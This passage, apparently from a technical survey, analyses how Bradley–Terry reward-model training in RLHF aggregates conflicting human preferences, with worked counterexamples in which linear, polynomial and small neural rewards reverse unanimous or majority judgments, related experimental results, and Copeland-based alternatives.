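Suppose first that the developer can set each option's score without affecting the others, and that evaluators judge all pairs equally often. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then ranks the options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers it to a randomly chosen option.

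To prove this, write P(a, b) for the share of evaluators who prefer a to b, with P(a, a) set to 1/2, and σ for the logistic function. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in r(a) makes no difference to first order, which requires

Σ_b [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b)] = 0.

The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for a as the evaluators gave it. Dividing by the number of options gives

Borda(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

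The right-hand side depends on a only through r(a) and increases with r(a), so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the ranking result for RLHF with evaluators who differ in ways that are not in the reward model's input. They add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, because without it the loss may have no minimum. For example, if everyone ranks a first, the loss keeps falling as r(a) increases.

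With free scores, unanimity always holds. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to some third option c also prefers a to c, so a does at least as well as b against every other option. Since a also beats b directly, it has the higher Borda score.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail, meaning that the fitted rewards can rank options differently from the majority. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three options a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. The majority ranking is a, b, c. But b wins an average of 70% of its comparisons (40% against a and 100% against c), while a wins 60% against each of the others. The fitted rewards therefore put b first, at about 1.55, followed by a at 1.24 and c at 0.

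This outcome is not obviously wrong, since nobody ranks b last and 40% of evaluators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. But adding c, which nobody ranks first, changes the order of a and b, since a would have the higher reward if the data contained only those two. The 60% who rank a first could also give it the highest reward by falsely ranking b last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport.

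### What a linear fit matches

With a linear reward, the developer can change only the weights, and each weight affects many scores. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to zero gives

Σ_a (predicted wins of a − recorded wins of a) · x_a = 0.

Fitting a linear model gives one equation for each feature, whereas fitting free scores gives one for each option. With d features and at most d + 1 options in general position, the weights can produce any set of gaps between scores, so the linear model fits the same gaps as free scores and ranks options by Borda score. With more options, the model can predict too many wins for one option and too few for another, as long as the errors sum to zero when weighted by each feature. The proof of unanimity then fails, because the model need not predict more wins for an option that everyone prefers to another, even though that option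 has more recorded wins.

### Finite and diverging weights

If some θ fits every comparison in a dataset, the loss has no minimum. Multiplying θ by 10 makes every gap ten times as large, which shrinks every penalty. The penalty is 0.60 for a gap of 0.2, 0.13 for a gap of 2, and almost zero for a gap of 20. The total approaches zero as the weights grow, but no finite weights reach it. Ge and colleagues handle this case by accepting any ranking that can be produced by weights with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

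If some linear reward fits every comparison in the dataset, training will find one, provided nothing stops the weights from growing. Each comparison that the reward ties or reverses adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss, so once the total falls below that figure, the reward fits every comparison.

Disagreement among evaluators can keep the weights θ from growing without limit. When evaluators split two to one on a pair, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.64, when the gap is 0.69, and it rises to 3.3 when the gap is 10. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that if the difference vectors of the disputed comparisons span the feature space, θ cannot grow in any direction without widening a disputed gap, so the best weights are finite.

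If the disputed comparisons do not span the feature space, some weights can diverge while others converge. For example, if evaluators all prefer the more accurate of two equally long answers but split two to one over whether the longer of two equally accurate answers is better, the weight on accuracy grows without limit while the weight on length converges.

### The theorem on loss-based training

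Ge and colleagues ask whether the best linear fit respects unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Their theorem covers a family of training methods that includes Bradley–Terry. These methods minimise the sum of a penalty ℓ(x) over all recorded choices, where x is the reward of the rejected option minus the reward of the chosen one. For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

Suppose that ℓ is never negative, that it takes some value below ℓ(0), and that it is either

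- convex and nondecreasing, or
- strictly convex, whether or not it is nondecreasing.

Then there are sets of linear evaluators for which the method violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

The theorem also applies to the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + x), and the exponential loss, e^x. The condition that ℓ fall below ℓ(0) rules out penalties such as max(0, x), for which θ = 0 is optimal and every ranking is equally acceptable. Convexity rules out a loss that counts reversed comparisons. Later sections cover Hollender and Kraiczy's extension to polynomial and neural-network rewards, and the rules that do meet both requirements.

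The theorem establishes that failures exist for each such loss, but not how common they are. These failures occur even when the learner has every evaluator's complete ranking, so more data of the same kind would not help.

### A unanimous preference that training reverses

The proof uses six options in two groups of three. The first group is a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The second consists of near-copies at

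- a′ = (2 − ε, 1),
- b′ = (1 − ε, 1), and
- c′ = (−ε, δε),

where ε and δ are small positive numbers. The table takes ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. Two thirds of the evaluators have weights (1, 3) and the other third have weights (−1, 0).

| Option | Features | Reward for two thirds | Reward for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
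| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger camp ranks the options a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the smaller camp ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The camps disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only that c′ is better than c.

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about (0.42, 0.09), which rank c above c′ although every evaluator prefers c′ to c. The fit therefore violates unanimity. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, since the larger camp's ranking is the majority ranking. That ranking is feasible, because the larger camp's own weights produce it, so the restriction to linear rewards does not force these violations. The fitted weights also fall outside the cone of nonnegative combinations of the evaluators' weights, as must the weights of any linear reward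 that reverses a unanimous preference.

The fit follows from the case where ε shrinks to zero and each copy merges with its original. Three options remain, and two weights can set the gaps between them freely. With a two-to-one split on every pair, the best gaps are about 0.47 between a and b and 0.47 between b and c, as in the medical example. The resulting weights are (0.47, 0), with the second at zero because the first already produces both gaps. Under these weights, moving a small distance from c in the direction of c′ lowers the reward. By continuity, the same is true of the best weights when ε is small but positive.

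Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than twice the first. With the numbers in the table, the best weights on that boundary reduce the average penalty on the unanimous pair by about 0.02 but raise the total on the other pairs by about 0.05. Training leaves the unanimous pair reversed because that gives a lower overall penalty.

The published proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues note and describe as correctable. The proof gives the larger camp weights of (1, 1), but these give c′ a negative reward, −ε + δε, so the larger camp would prefer c. Weights of (1, K) work for any K greater than 1/δ. The table uses K = 3 and 1/δ = 2.

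Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the example works with only one near-copy. If we drop a′ and b′, the fitted weights approach about (0.36, 0.17) as ε shrinks, and c still outranks c′. With two features, three options that do not lie on a line cannot produce a violation, because the weights can produce any differences between their scores.

### A limited budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example with only one evaluator. The example fixes the length of θ at 1 and has three options, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The evaluator has weights (0.5, 1), which give a, b and c scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.05 respectively, so the ranking is a, c, b. Scaled to length 1, these weights are about (0.45, 0.89), and they fit all three comparisons with a total loss of 1.68.

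Training can reach a lower loss by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. This gives large gaps to the two comparisons that involve a, because their difference vectors, (1, 0) and (1.1, −0.1), are long. The difference vector of c over b is only (−0.1, 0.1), so weights of length 1 can give it a gap of at most 0.14, and its penalty stays close to 0.69. The best weights of length 1 are about (1.00, 0.06), with a loss of 1.34. They rank b above c, although the only evaluator preferred c.

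The limit on the weight vector's length forces training to trade off how well it fits different comparisons. Without that limit, the developer could fit every comparison from a single evaluator by multiplying the evaluator's own weights by a large number. When several evaluators disagree, the disputed comparisons impose a similar limit, even if the developer sets none. Comparisons with long difference vectors, or in directions that occur often in the data, then have the most influence on the trade-off. In the six-option example, the unanimous comparison has a very short difference vector, while the twelve comparisons that do not pair an option with its own near-copy have long ones.

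An experiment on real reward models shows the same dependence on length. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed how much each pair of responses changes a reward model during training. For the linear head, the size of the change is exactly

(1 − σ(reward gap)) × (length of the difference vector).

The first factor measures the model's error, so it should matter. Because of the second, when two pairs have equal errors but one pair's embeddings are twice as far apart, that pair has twice the effect. The researchers grouped pairs by reward gap and confirmed that, within each group, updates to the whole model also grew with the distance between embeddings.

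In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest embeddings and produced the smallest updates. One such pair is a correct piece of code and a nearly identical one with a logical error. When Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's contribution to offset its distance, accuracy on the reasoning category rose by more than 5% in some of their tests. This is good evidence that short difference vectors get too little weight in practice. However, it concerns single training steps and does not show how often a fully trained model reverses a comparison on which evaluators agree.

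### Fits of the earlier examples

In the earlier examples of majority conflict, no linear reward can satisfy every majority. The table gives the Bradley–Terry fit for each example.

| Example | Majority preferences | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle, three equal types | a over b, b over c, c over a | all equal |
| Cycle, shares of 45%, 35% and 20% | a over b, b over c, c over a | b 0.55, a 0.48, c 0 |
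| Four options in a plane | a, p₁, p₂, p₃ | p₁ 0.34, a and p₂ 0, p₃ −0.34 |
| Four points of the compass | north, south, east, west | north 0.46, east 0.17, south −0.15, west −0.17 |
| Seven options | a, e₁, e₂, e₃, −e₃, −e₂, −e₁ | e₁ 2.8, e₂ 2.4, e₃ 2.0, a 1.8, −e₃ −2.0, −e₂ −2.4, −e₁ −2.8 |

In the symmetric cycle, every option wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward. For the three prompts that each had one label, the difference vectors sum to zero, so widening the reward gap on one prompt narrows or reverses the gap on another. The loss is therefore lowest when both responses to each prompt get the same reward. Equal rewards are reasonable when the conflict is perfectly balanced, but they provide no training signal.

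With unequal shares, training contradicts more majorities than it has to. The ranking a, b, c would contradict only the narrowest majority, the 55% who prefer c to a. The fitted ranking, b, a, c, contradicts that majority and also the 65% who prefer a to b. Option b ranks first because 80% prefer it to c, and the Borda score counts the size of a majority as well as its direction.

In the four-option example, training gives weights of about (0.34, 0), which tie the majority's favourite, a, with p₂ for second place. No linear reward can rank a first, but the first evaluator's weights rank it alone in second place and contradict only one majority preference. If each option's score could be fitted freely, a would rank first because it has the highest Borda score.

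The seven-option example has a larger gap between what is possible and what training finds. Each evaluator's own weights rank option a second, but the fit ranks it fourth, below e₁, e₂ and e₃, although evaluators prefer a to each of them by two to one. Training does better in the compass example, where the fit reverses only the majority preference between south and east. Any linear reward must reverse at least one majority preference there.

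### Reversals in real preference data

Nasipuri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether real failures come from representation or from training. They fitted two linear rewards to the same comparisons from the Habermas Machine dataset, with every weight between −1 and 1. One minimised the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other came from a linear program that directly penalises reversed majority comparisons. They then repeated the test with the embeddings compressed to fewer features. Each row below covers 500 groups of five people.

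| Features | Majority comparisons reversed: Bradley–Terry | Majority comparisons reversed: linear program | Unanimous comparisons reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous comparisons reversed: linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The first two columns of percentages include the unanimous comparisons. With 150 features, both methods reverse about a quarter of the comparisons, so much of the Bradley–Terry error may be unavoidable for any linear reward on those features. With all 768 features, the Bradley–Terry fit reverses 17.5%, but the linear program finds weights that reverse only 1.4%, so most of the Bradley–Terry errors there come from training.

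The comparison somewhat favours the linear program. The researchers designed it to reduce the errors they counted, and they counted them on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. Bradley–Terry training optimises for the size of each majority as well as its direction. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry optimisation after at most 100 steps, which may not have been enough to reach the minimum with 768 weights.

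On unanimous comparisons, Bradley–Terry did slightly better than the program in the table's rows for 150, 250 and 500 features, but slightly worse in smaller tests with 100 groups and 25 to 75 features. The results in the table may be because a 5–0 vote has more influence on the Bradley–Terry loss than a 3–2 vote, whereas the program treats both alike. The theorem proves that this extra influence can still be too weak to make the learned ranking match a unanimous vote. In the tests with 500 groups, this happened for between 2% and 8% of unanimous comparisons.

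### From reward errors to the language model

At its exact optimum, the reinforcement learning step multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(β × reward gap), so a large β magnifies errors in the reward.

In the six-option example, c scores about 0.04 more than c′. If β is 10 and the language model wrote the two equally often before training, it writes c about 59% of the time afterwards, counting only those two responses, although every evaluator prefers c′. In the four-option example, p₁ scores 0.34 more than a, so training multiplies the odds of p₁ over a by about 30, even though two of the three evaluators prefer a.

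When the rewards are equal, as in the symmetric cycle, this step does not change the language model's relative odds of producing the three responses. The odds rank the responses in the same order as before, which may not match any evaluator's ranking.

The reversed pair in the six-option example has nearly identical features, so the mistake may be harmless, but only if the features capture what people care about. The two pieces of code that Xie and colleagues describe also have very similar embeddings, but only one of them works.

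### How much unanimity matters

One objection is that large groups hardly ever agree completely. If 20 people chose independently and at random between two responses, they would all agree about once in 500,000 comparisons. Real people agree more often than that, but unanimity still becomes rarer as the group grows. Halpern and colleagues accept this but defend the requirement as a minimum standard, since violating it means ignoring the strongest consensus evaluators can express.

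The failure can also occur without exact unanimity. Suppose a few members of the larger camp had the weights (1, 1) from the original proof, and so preferred c to c′. The comparisons would favour c′ slightly less strongly, and the fitted model would still put c first. It would then reverse a 95% or 99% majority, which is nearly as hard to justify as reversing a unanimous preference.

Unanimity is common when the evaluators are a few written principles. If their verdicts were random, two principles would agree on half of all comparisons, and three would agree on a quarter. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the requirement matters most in this setting, where violating it means giving the lower reward to a response that is better by every principle.

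A linear reward model can reverse a preference shared by both principles used to label its data, even when those principles are not opposed to each other. In one construction, two thirds of the labels come from a principle based only on helpfulness, and one third from a principle based only on harmlessness. The four responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0, 0), (0.001, 0.001), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75). The Bradley–Terry fit gives both features a weight close to −1, because those weights produce almost exactly the reward gaps that minimise the loss on the other comparisons. The second response therefore gets a lower reward than the first, although it is better on both counts.

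A developer who knew that the two features stood for helpfulness and harmlessness could prevent this by forbidding negative weights, but developers often know less. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When a developer trains one reward model on both parts, the model does not receive the criterion behind each label. The labels also do not show which responses are better on both criteria, unless someone judges the same pairs on each criterion.

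## Whether richer features or nonlinear rewards remove the problem

So far we have assumed fixed features and a linear reward. Adding features or using a more flexible formula would resolve some conflicts, but not majority cycles. A more flexible reward can also still reverse a unanimous preference after training.

### What more features can repair

In the earlier four-option example, the majority ranked a first, but no linear reward could do so because a was the average of p₁, p₂ and p₃. Suppose the developer adds a third feature that is 1 for a and 0 for the others. The weights (2, 1, 4) then give a, p₁, p₂ and p₃ rewards of 4, 2, 1 and −3, which matches the majority ranking. Similarly, adding squared length as a feature lets a linear reward represent an evaluator who likes answers of middling length. For lengths of 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 2 on length and −1 on its square gives rewards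 of 0, 1 and 0.

With enough features in general position, every ranking is feasible. The same tendency appears in real data from the Habermas Machine experiment, where the linear program reversed far fewer majority comparisons when it had more features.

Neither more features nor a nonlinear formula can repair a cycle, because the reward still gives each option one number.

Extra features can't raise the lowest loss that a linear reward can reach on a given dataset, since training can always give them a weight of zero, but they increase the amount of data needed to learn the weights. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) assume that all choices come from one true linear reward plus noise. With d features and n comparisons, the best guaranteed squared error in the reward gaps is proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter,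 it falls to about k·log(d/k)/n. For 10 relevant features out of 4,096, the error is about a seventieth as large, ignoring constants.

### Two sources of loss

To separate what features can fix from what they can't, Dong and colleagues let the reward be any function of the features. They compare its Bradley–Terry loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows the true win rate for every pair and doesn't have to use scores. Let p be the true win rate for a pair of responses, and q the rate that the reward predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from this one. Then

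excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q),

where KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from differences that the features hide. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from win rates that the features reveal but the scores fail to match. The split is exact because q must be the same for all pairs that look alike, so only their average win rate affects how well q fits them.

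The table gives the best reward's excess loss per comparison of two different responses. It uses the earlier cycle of three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in which each win rate is two thirds.

| Features available | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With only the first feature, the first and third responses have the same feature value. The second response loses to one and beats the other, so its average win rate against them is one half, which equal rewards fit perfectly. With both features, all three win rates are visible. The reward gaps needed to match them (their log-odds) sum to 3 ln 2 around the cycle, but the gaps between actual rewards must sum to zero. The best reward again makes all three responses equal. Adding the second feature therefore moves the whole loss from one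 column to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), win rates have an exact Bradley–Terry reward if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This is stricter than having no majority cycle. In the medical example, two thirds of evaluators preferred b to c, c to a and b to a. The log-odds around the loop from b to c to a and back to b sum to ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 2 = ln 2, not zero. The fit therefore has an agreement cost of about 0.006 per comparison, roughly a tenth of that for the cycle, even though it ranks all three answers as the majority does. So a positive agreement cost may mean only that the reward gets the sizes of some majorities wrong.

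### What the lower bound establishes

Dong and colleagues also prove that

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½L²C.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃, and δ can be any number between 0 and ½. C is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle under the averaged win rates p̃, with every majority at least ½ + δ. Each cycle counts in proportion to p̃(1 − p̃) for its most lopsided pair. L is the log-odds of a majority of ½ + δ.

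They assume that each larger set of features distinguishes every pair of responses that the smaller set did, so e can only fall or stay the same as features are added. They prove that, for δ below ¼, C is at least a constant minus 3e/δ², where the constant depends on how common stronger cycles are in the true win rates. This lower limit rises as e falls, but C itself may rise or fall.

The bound also covers only rewards whose predictions are no further from 50% than the averaged win rates. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it excludes the best reward in the medical example, which predicts that b beats a 72% of the time, although the true rate is 67%.

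The conclusion that the richest features can be worse than an intermediate set is too strong if it refers to the best reward available. Any function of the smaller set of features is also a function of the larger set, so adding features cannot raise the lowest attainable excess loss. In the three-response example, this loss is 0.038 with either one feature or both when we average over all random draws, including those that pick the same response twice. The lower bound on the loss has two terms that move in opposite directions, and it falls from 0.037 with one feature to 0.012 with both.

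According to the theory, the embedding loss is zero once the features distinguish all responses, and further features cannot reduce the agreement cost that remains. If evaluators' rewards change gradually from one response to a similar one, features that merge only very similar responses already have little embedding loss, so finer distinctions would gain little. Dong and colleagues extend the split between embedding loss and agreement cost to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

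### Experiments with more and fewer features

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated choices and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). In the simulations, several types of evaluator agreed on part of their ranking, but other parts of their rewards differed in ways that could create cycles. Each item had a binary code, and the researchers varied how many digits they kept. For the real data, they computed features with two pretrained sentence encoders. Items that the features could not distinguish shared one score, but the scores were otherwise unconstrained, so any misfit came from using a scalar reward, not a linear one.

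As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both in the simulations and on the real data. This supports the main idea that finer features expose disagreements that coarser ones average away. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, but that is weaker evidence of a real optimum. In the simulations, each longer code contains the shorter ones, so the best possible total could not have risen. Any increase there must come from how the researchers fitted the scores, using gradient descent with shrinking steps.

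They also studied training the features and the reward together over repeated rounds. In each round, the developer fits both to comparisons among the current responses, then makes high-reward responses more common and collects new comparisons. The embedding error rises in a round if the pairs with the largest error tend to be those whose responses become more common. Nothing in the training objective prevents the embedding error or the share of cycles from rising. In a simulation of 10 rounds, the embedding error and the total excess loss grew, while the agreement cost rose in some settings and fell in others.

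Another result is that the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. Dong and colleagues treat this as a degenerate outcome because the reward no longer ranks anything, but a language model that had learned to write only its best answer would also meet the condition. More importantly, these results concern a loop in which the reward changes its own training data, so they don't show that training features and reward together on one fixed dataset causes problems.

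### Polynomial rewards

A polynomial reward can multiply features together. With two features x and y, a degree-2 polynomial is a weighted sum of x, y, x², xy and y², so it is a linear reward on five features. It can represent an evaluator who wants code only when the user asked for it.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for any fixed degree, there are linear evaluators and options for which the polynomial reward of at most that degree with the lowest training penalty still violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem covers every penalty that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, including Bradley–Terry's. Two features and two types of evaluator are enough for this failure to occur.

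For degree 2, the construction has eight options. Two thirds of the evaluators care only about x, and one third care only about y. From c₁ to c₇, x rises and y falls, so the two groups rank these seven options in opposite orders. The eighth option, c₀, is at (δ, δ) for a tiny positive δ. It has slightly more of both features than c₁, so everyone prefers it to c₁. The groups disagree about every other pair.

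| Option | x | y | Best score if c₀ and c₁ coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₂ | 1.27 | −1.54 | 0.27 |
| c₃ | 1.44 | −1.88 | 0.44 |
| c₄ | 1.62 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| c₅ | 2.79 | −3.58 | 0.79 |
| c₆ | 2.97 | −3.94 | 0.97 |
| c₇ | 3.16 | −4.32 | 1.16 |

The proof starts with δ = 0, so c₀ and c₁ coincide and must share a score. If the developer could choose all the other scores freely, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest at the values in the last column. The positions are chosen so that −x − y gives these scores. A quadratic reward can therefore reach the lowest possible loss.

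No other quadratic does so, except this one with a constant added. Options c₂, c₃ and c₄ lie on the line 2x + y = 1, and c₅, c₆ and c₇ lie on the line 2x + y = 2. If another quadratic gave the same seven scores, the difference between the two would be zero at three points on each line. A quadratic that is not zero all along a line has at most two zeros on it, so the difference would be zero along both lines. It would therefore be a constant multiple of (2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2). This product equals 2 at c₁, where the difference is also zero, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

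Finally, let δ be slightly above zero. The best quadratic changes only slightly, so near c₁ it still falls as x and y rise. It gives c₀ a reward of about −2δ and c₁ a reward of 0, which reverses the unanimous preference. The larger group's ranking is the majority ranking, and x alone reproduces it, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency. As with linear rewards, getting one short comparison wrong adds less to the loss than fitting the long ones removes.

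For a higher degree k, the counterexample needs k parallel lines with k + 1 options on each, plus c₀ and c₁, for a total of k(k + 1) + 2 options. This number depends on the degree, which is why the theorem does not cover unrestricted rewards. Although each degree fails on some dataset, no single dataset makes every degree fail. For example, a polynomial of degree 7 can give the eight options above any scores, so the fit ranks them by Borda score, which respects unanimity.

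Giving the reward that much freedom also has a drawback. With free scores, the Bradley–Terry fit puts c₀ more than half a point above c₁, however close together they are. Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement called robustness to approximate clones, under which two nearly identical responses should get nearly the same reward. Here the reward can match the unanimous preference only by changing very steeply between two almost identical responses. A developer wants that steep change if the small difference is a bug in code, but would probably prefer a smoother reward if it is a change of wording.

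### Small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line in the feature plane and rises linearly on the other, and the reward is a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant. They show that for every fixed number of units of at least two, the best network can still violate unanimity under some finite limit on the size of the parameters.

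The units' lines divide the plane into regions, and the reward is linear within each. The proof places enough options in each of several strips that at least three from the same strip must fall in one region of any competing network. Three options that do not lie on a line determine a linear function, so they fix the best network's slope in that region. Repeating this for each strip fixes the slope near the pair everyone agrees on, and it has the wrong sign. The limit on the parameters guarantees that a best network exists and that moving one option slightly cannot change it completely.

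The construction uses 27 options for a network with two units. For 256 units, it uses about 25 million, and every evaluator compares every pair. *Pragma-VL* (2026) uses a reward head of this size, with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. A construction with fewer options may exist, but the theorem alone is weak evidence that a network of this size would fail on an ordinary dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of any fixed architecture.

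### How well a linear head describes real reward models

Linear heads are common in practice. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, and all of them have a linear head on 1,024 to 6,144 features. This sample favours linear heads, because the method being tested edits the head's weight vector. The assumption that the features stay fixed is less realistic. *CRISP* (2026), for example, adds a randomly initialised linear head to a language model and trains the head and the whole language model together on the Bradley–Terry loss.

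If training can change the features, it can move option a away from the average of p₁, p₂ and p₃, or separate two pieces of code that started with almost the same embedding. A large enough network could in principle fit the training responses as well as free scores do, and so respect unanimity on them.

If training reaches a point where no small change in the head's weights lowers the loss, the linear theory's balance condition still holds: predicted and recorded wins must balance on each of the final features, just as they do when the features are fixed. Even then, the model can reverse a preference that all the evaluators share. Whether it does depends on the features learned in training, which the linear theory does not predict.

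Experiments suggest that fixed-feature theory can still be a useful guide when the features are trained. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) assumed fixed features in their analysis but trained every parameter in their tests. Their theory implies that training on a comparison raises the reward of any other response whose features resemble those of the preferred response more than those of the rejected one. A linear head should therefore treat a paraphrase much like the original. The researchers trained reward models based on four small language models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Models with a linear head ranked paraphrased responses correctly every time, compared with about 2% of the time for models that computed the reward from the language model's own word probabilities.

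The second experiment compared fixed and trained features. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, put a linear head with 2,048 weights on a frozen model that reads images and text. Training the whole model instead of only the head on 15,000 curated preference pairs raised accuracy on a standard test by 11 points, to 61.3%. On pairs made up of an image caption and a copy with an error added, the frozen model did as well as the fully trained one. In a larger version of the model, taking the fixed features from an intermediate layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points.

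The fixed-feature assumption seems to matter little when one clear rule decides every comparison, as with the altered captions, and more when the preferences are harder to read from the original features. Freezing can sometimes help on new data. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench by 2.6 points. A 3-billion-parameter model did not gain in the same way, and freezing could lower accuracy on data like the training set. These experiments measure accuracy against a single label per pair, so they do not show how often a fully trained reward model reverses a preference that all its evaluators share.

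## Methods for choosing one linear reward from conflicting judgments

Bradley–Terry training can reverse a unanimous preference or fail to reproduce a majority ranking, even when other weights on the same features would avoid both errors. A developer who wants to keep a single linear reward can change the rule that picks the weights or the comparisons it uses. The proposed methods differ mainly in what the developer must know about the evaluators.

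### Training on majority verdicts

The simplest change is to leave minority judgments out of the loss. Ge and colleagues study a loss that has one term for each pair with a majority preference and penalises the reward only for disagreeing with that majority. With the Bradley–Terry penalty, using this loss is the same as taking a majority vote on each pair before training, which some developers already do.

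This rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. When the majority ranking is feasible, some θ fits every comparison left in the loss, and training finds such a θ, as it does whenever one linear reward fits a whole dataset. In the earlier six-option example, ordinary training put c above c′ even though every evaluator preferred c′. Training with the majority-based loss instead gives the larger camp's ranking, which puts c′ above c.

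When a linear reward fits all the majorities, choosing it satisfies unanimity because every unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Unanimity can fail when no linear reward fits them all. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some set of evaluators.

The proof uses four features, nine options and five evaluators. Eight of the options are the unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ and their negatives, and the ninth, option a, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). Each evaluator gives the four features the weights 1, 3ε, 2ε and ε in some order, where ε is small. Each evaluator therefore ranks one unit vector first, option a second, the other three unit vectors next, and the negatives last.

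The majorities in the proof prefer a to everything else and every unit vector to the negative of every unit vector. Among the unit vectors, they prefer e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃, e₃ to e₄, e₄ to e₁, e₁ to e₃, and e₂ to e₄. Among the negatives, these preferences are reversed.

No θ can rank a first, for the same reason as in the seven-option example, so some other option must score at least as high as a. For each option that might do so, the table lists five evaluators who produce exactly the majorities above and all prefer a to that option. The entry 2134 stands for an evaluator who ranks the unit vectors in the order e₂, e₁, e₃, e₄.

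| Option that scores at least as high as a | Evaluators who all prefer a |
|---|---|
| e₁ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| e₂ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| e₃ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| e₄ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |
| Any negative | Any of the rows above |

In the top row, for example, nobody ranks e₁ first, so all five evaluators place it below a. The majorities are the same in every row, so a rule that uses only their directions returns the same weights for every row. Those weights violate unanimity in at least one row.

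In their main text, Ge and colleagues say these majorities form a complete ranking. The majorities actually contain the cycle e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, but the proof does not depend on this.

The theorem implies that if developers take a majority vote before training, no method of fitting a linear reward to the resulting labels can always preserve unanimous preferences.

### Filling positions by pairwise victories

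To satisfy both requirements, Ge and colleagues designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority. If every ranking were feasible, the rule would simply sort the options by this score. Since many rankings are not, it builds a feasible one from the top:

1. List every unanimous preference as a constraint on θ.
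2. Take the option with the highest Copeland score and use a linear program to test whether some θ ranks it first and satisfies all the constraints. If none does, try the option with the next highest score, and so on.
3. Fix the first position and fill the second in the same way, then the third, until every option has a place.

In the earlier four-option example, the majority ranking was a, p₁, p₂, p₃, but option a was the average of the others and could not come first. The Copeland scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. Option a fails the test and p₁ passes, so p₁ takes first place. Option a can then be second, p₂ third and p₃ fourth. This ranking reverses only the majority preference for a over p₁, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit also tied a with p₂. In the seven-option example, the same procedure ranks option a second, whereas Bradley–Terry training ranked it fourth.

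Ge and colleagues prove four guarantees:

- Unanimity holds because the rule imposes it as a constraint.
- Pairwise majority consistency holds because a majority ranking sorts the options by Copeland score, so the rule returns it whenever it is feasible.
- An option that more than half the evaluators rank first comes first. It beats every other option, and the rankings of its supporters show that first place is feasible.
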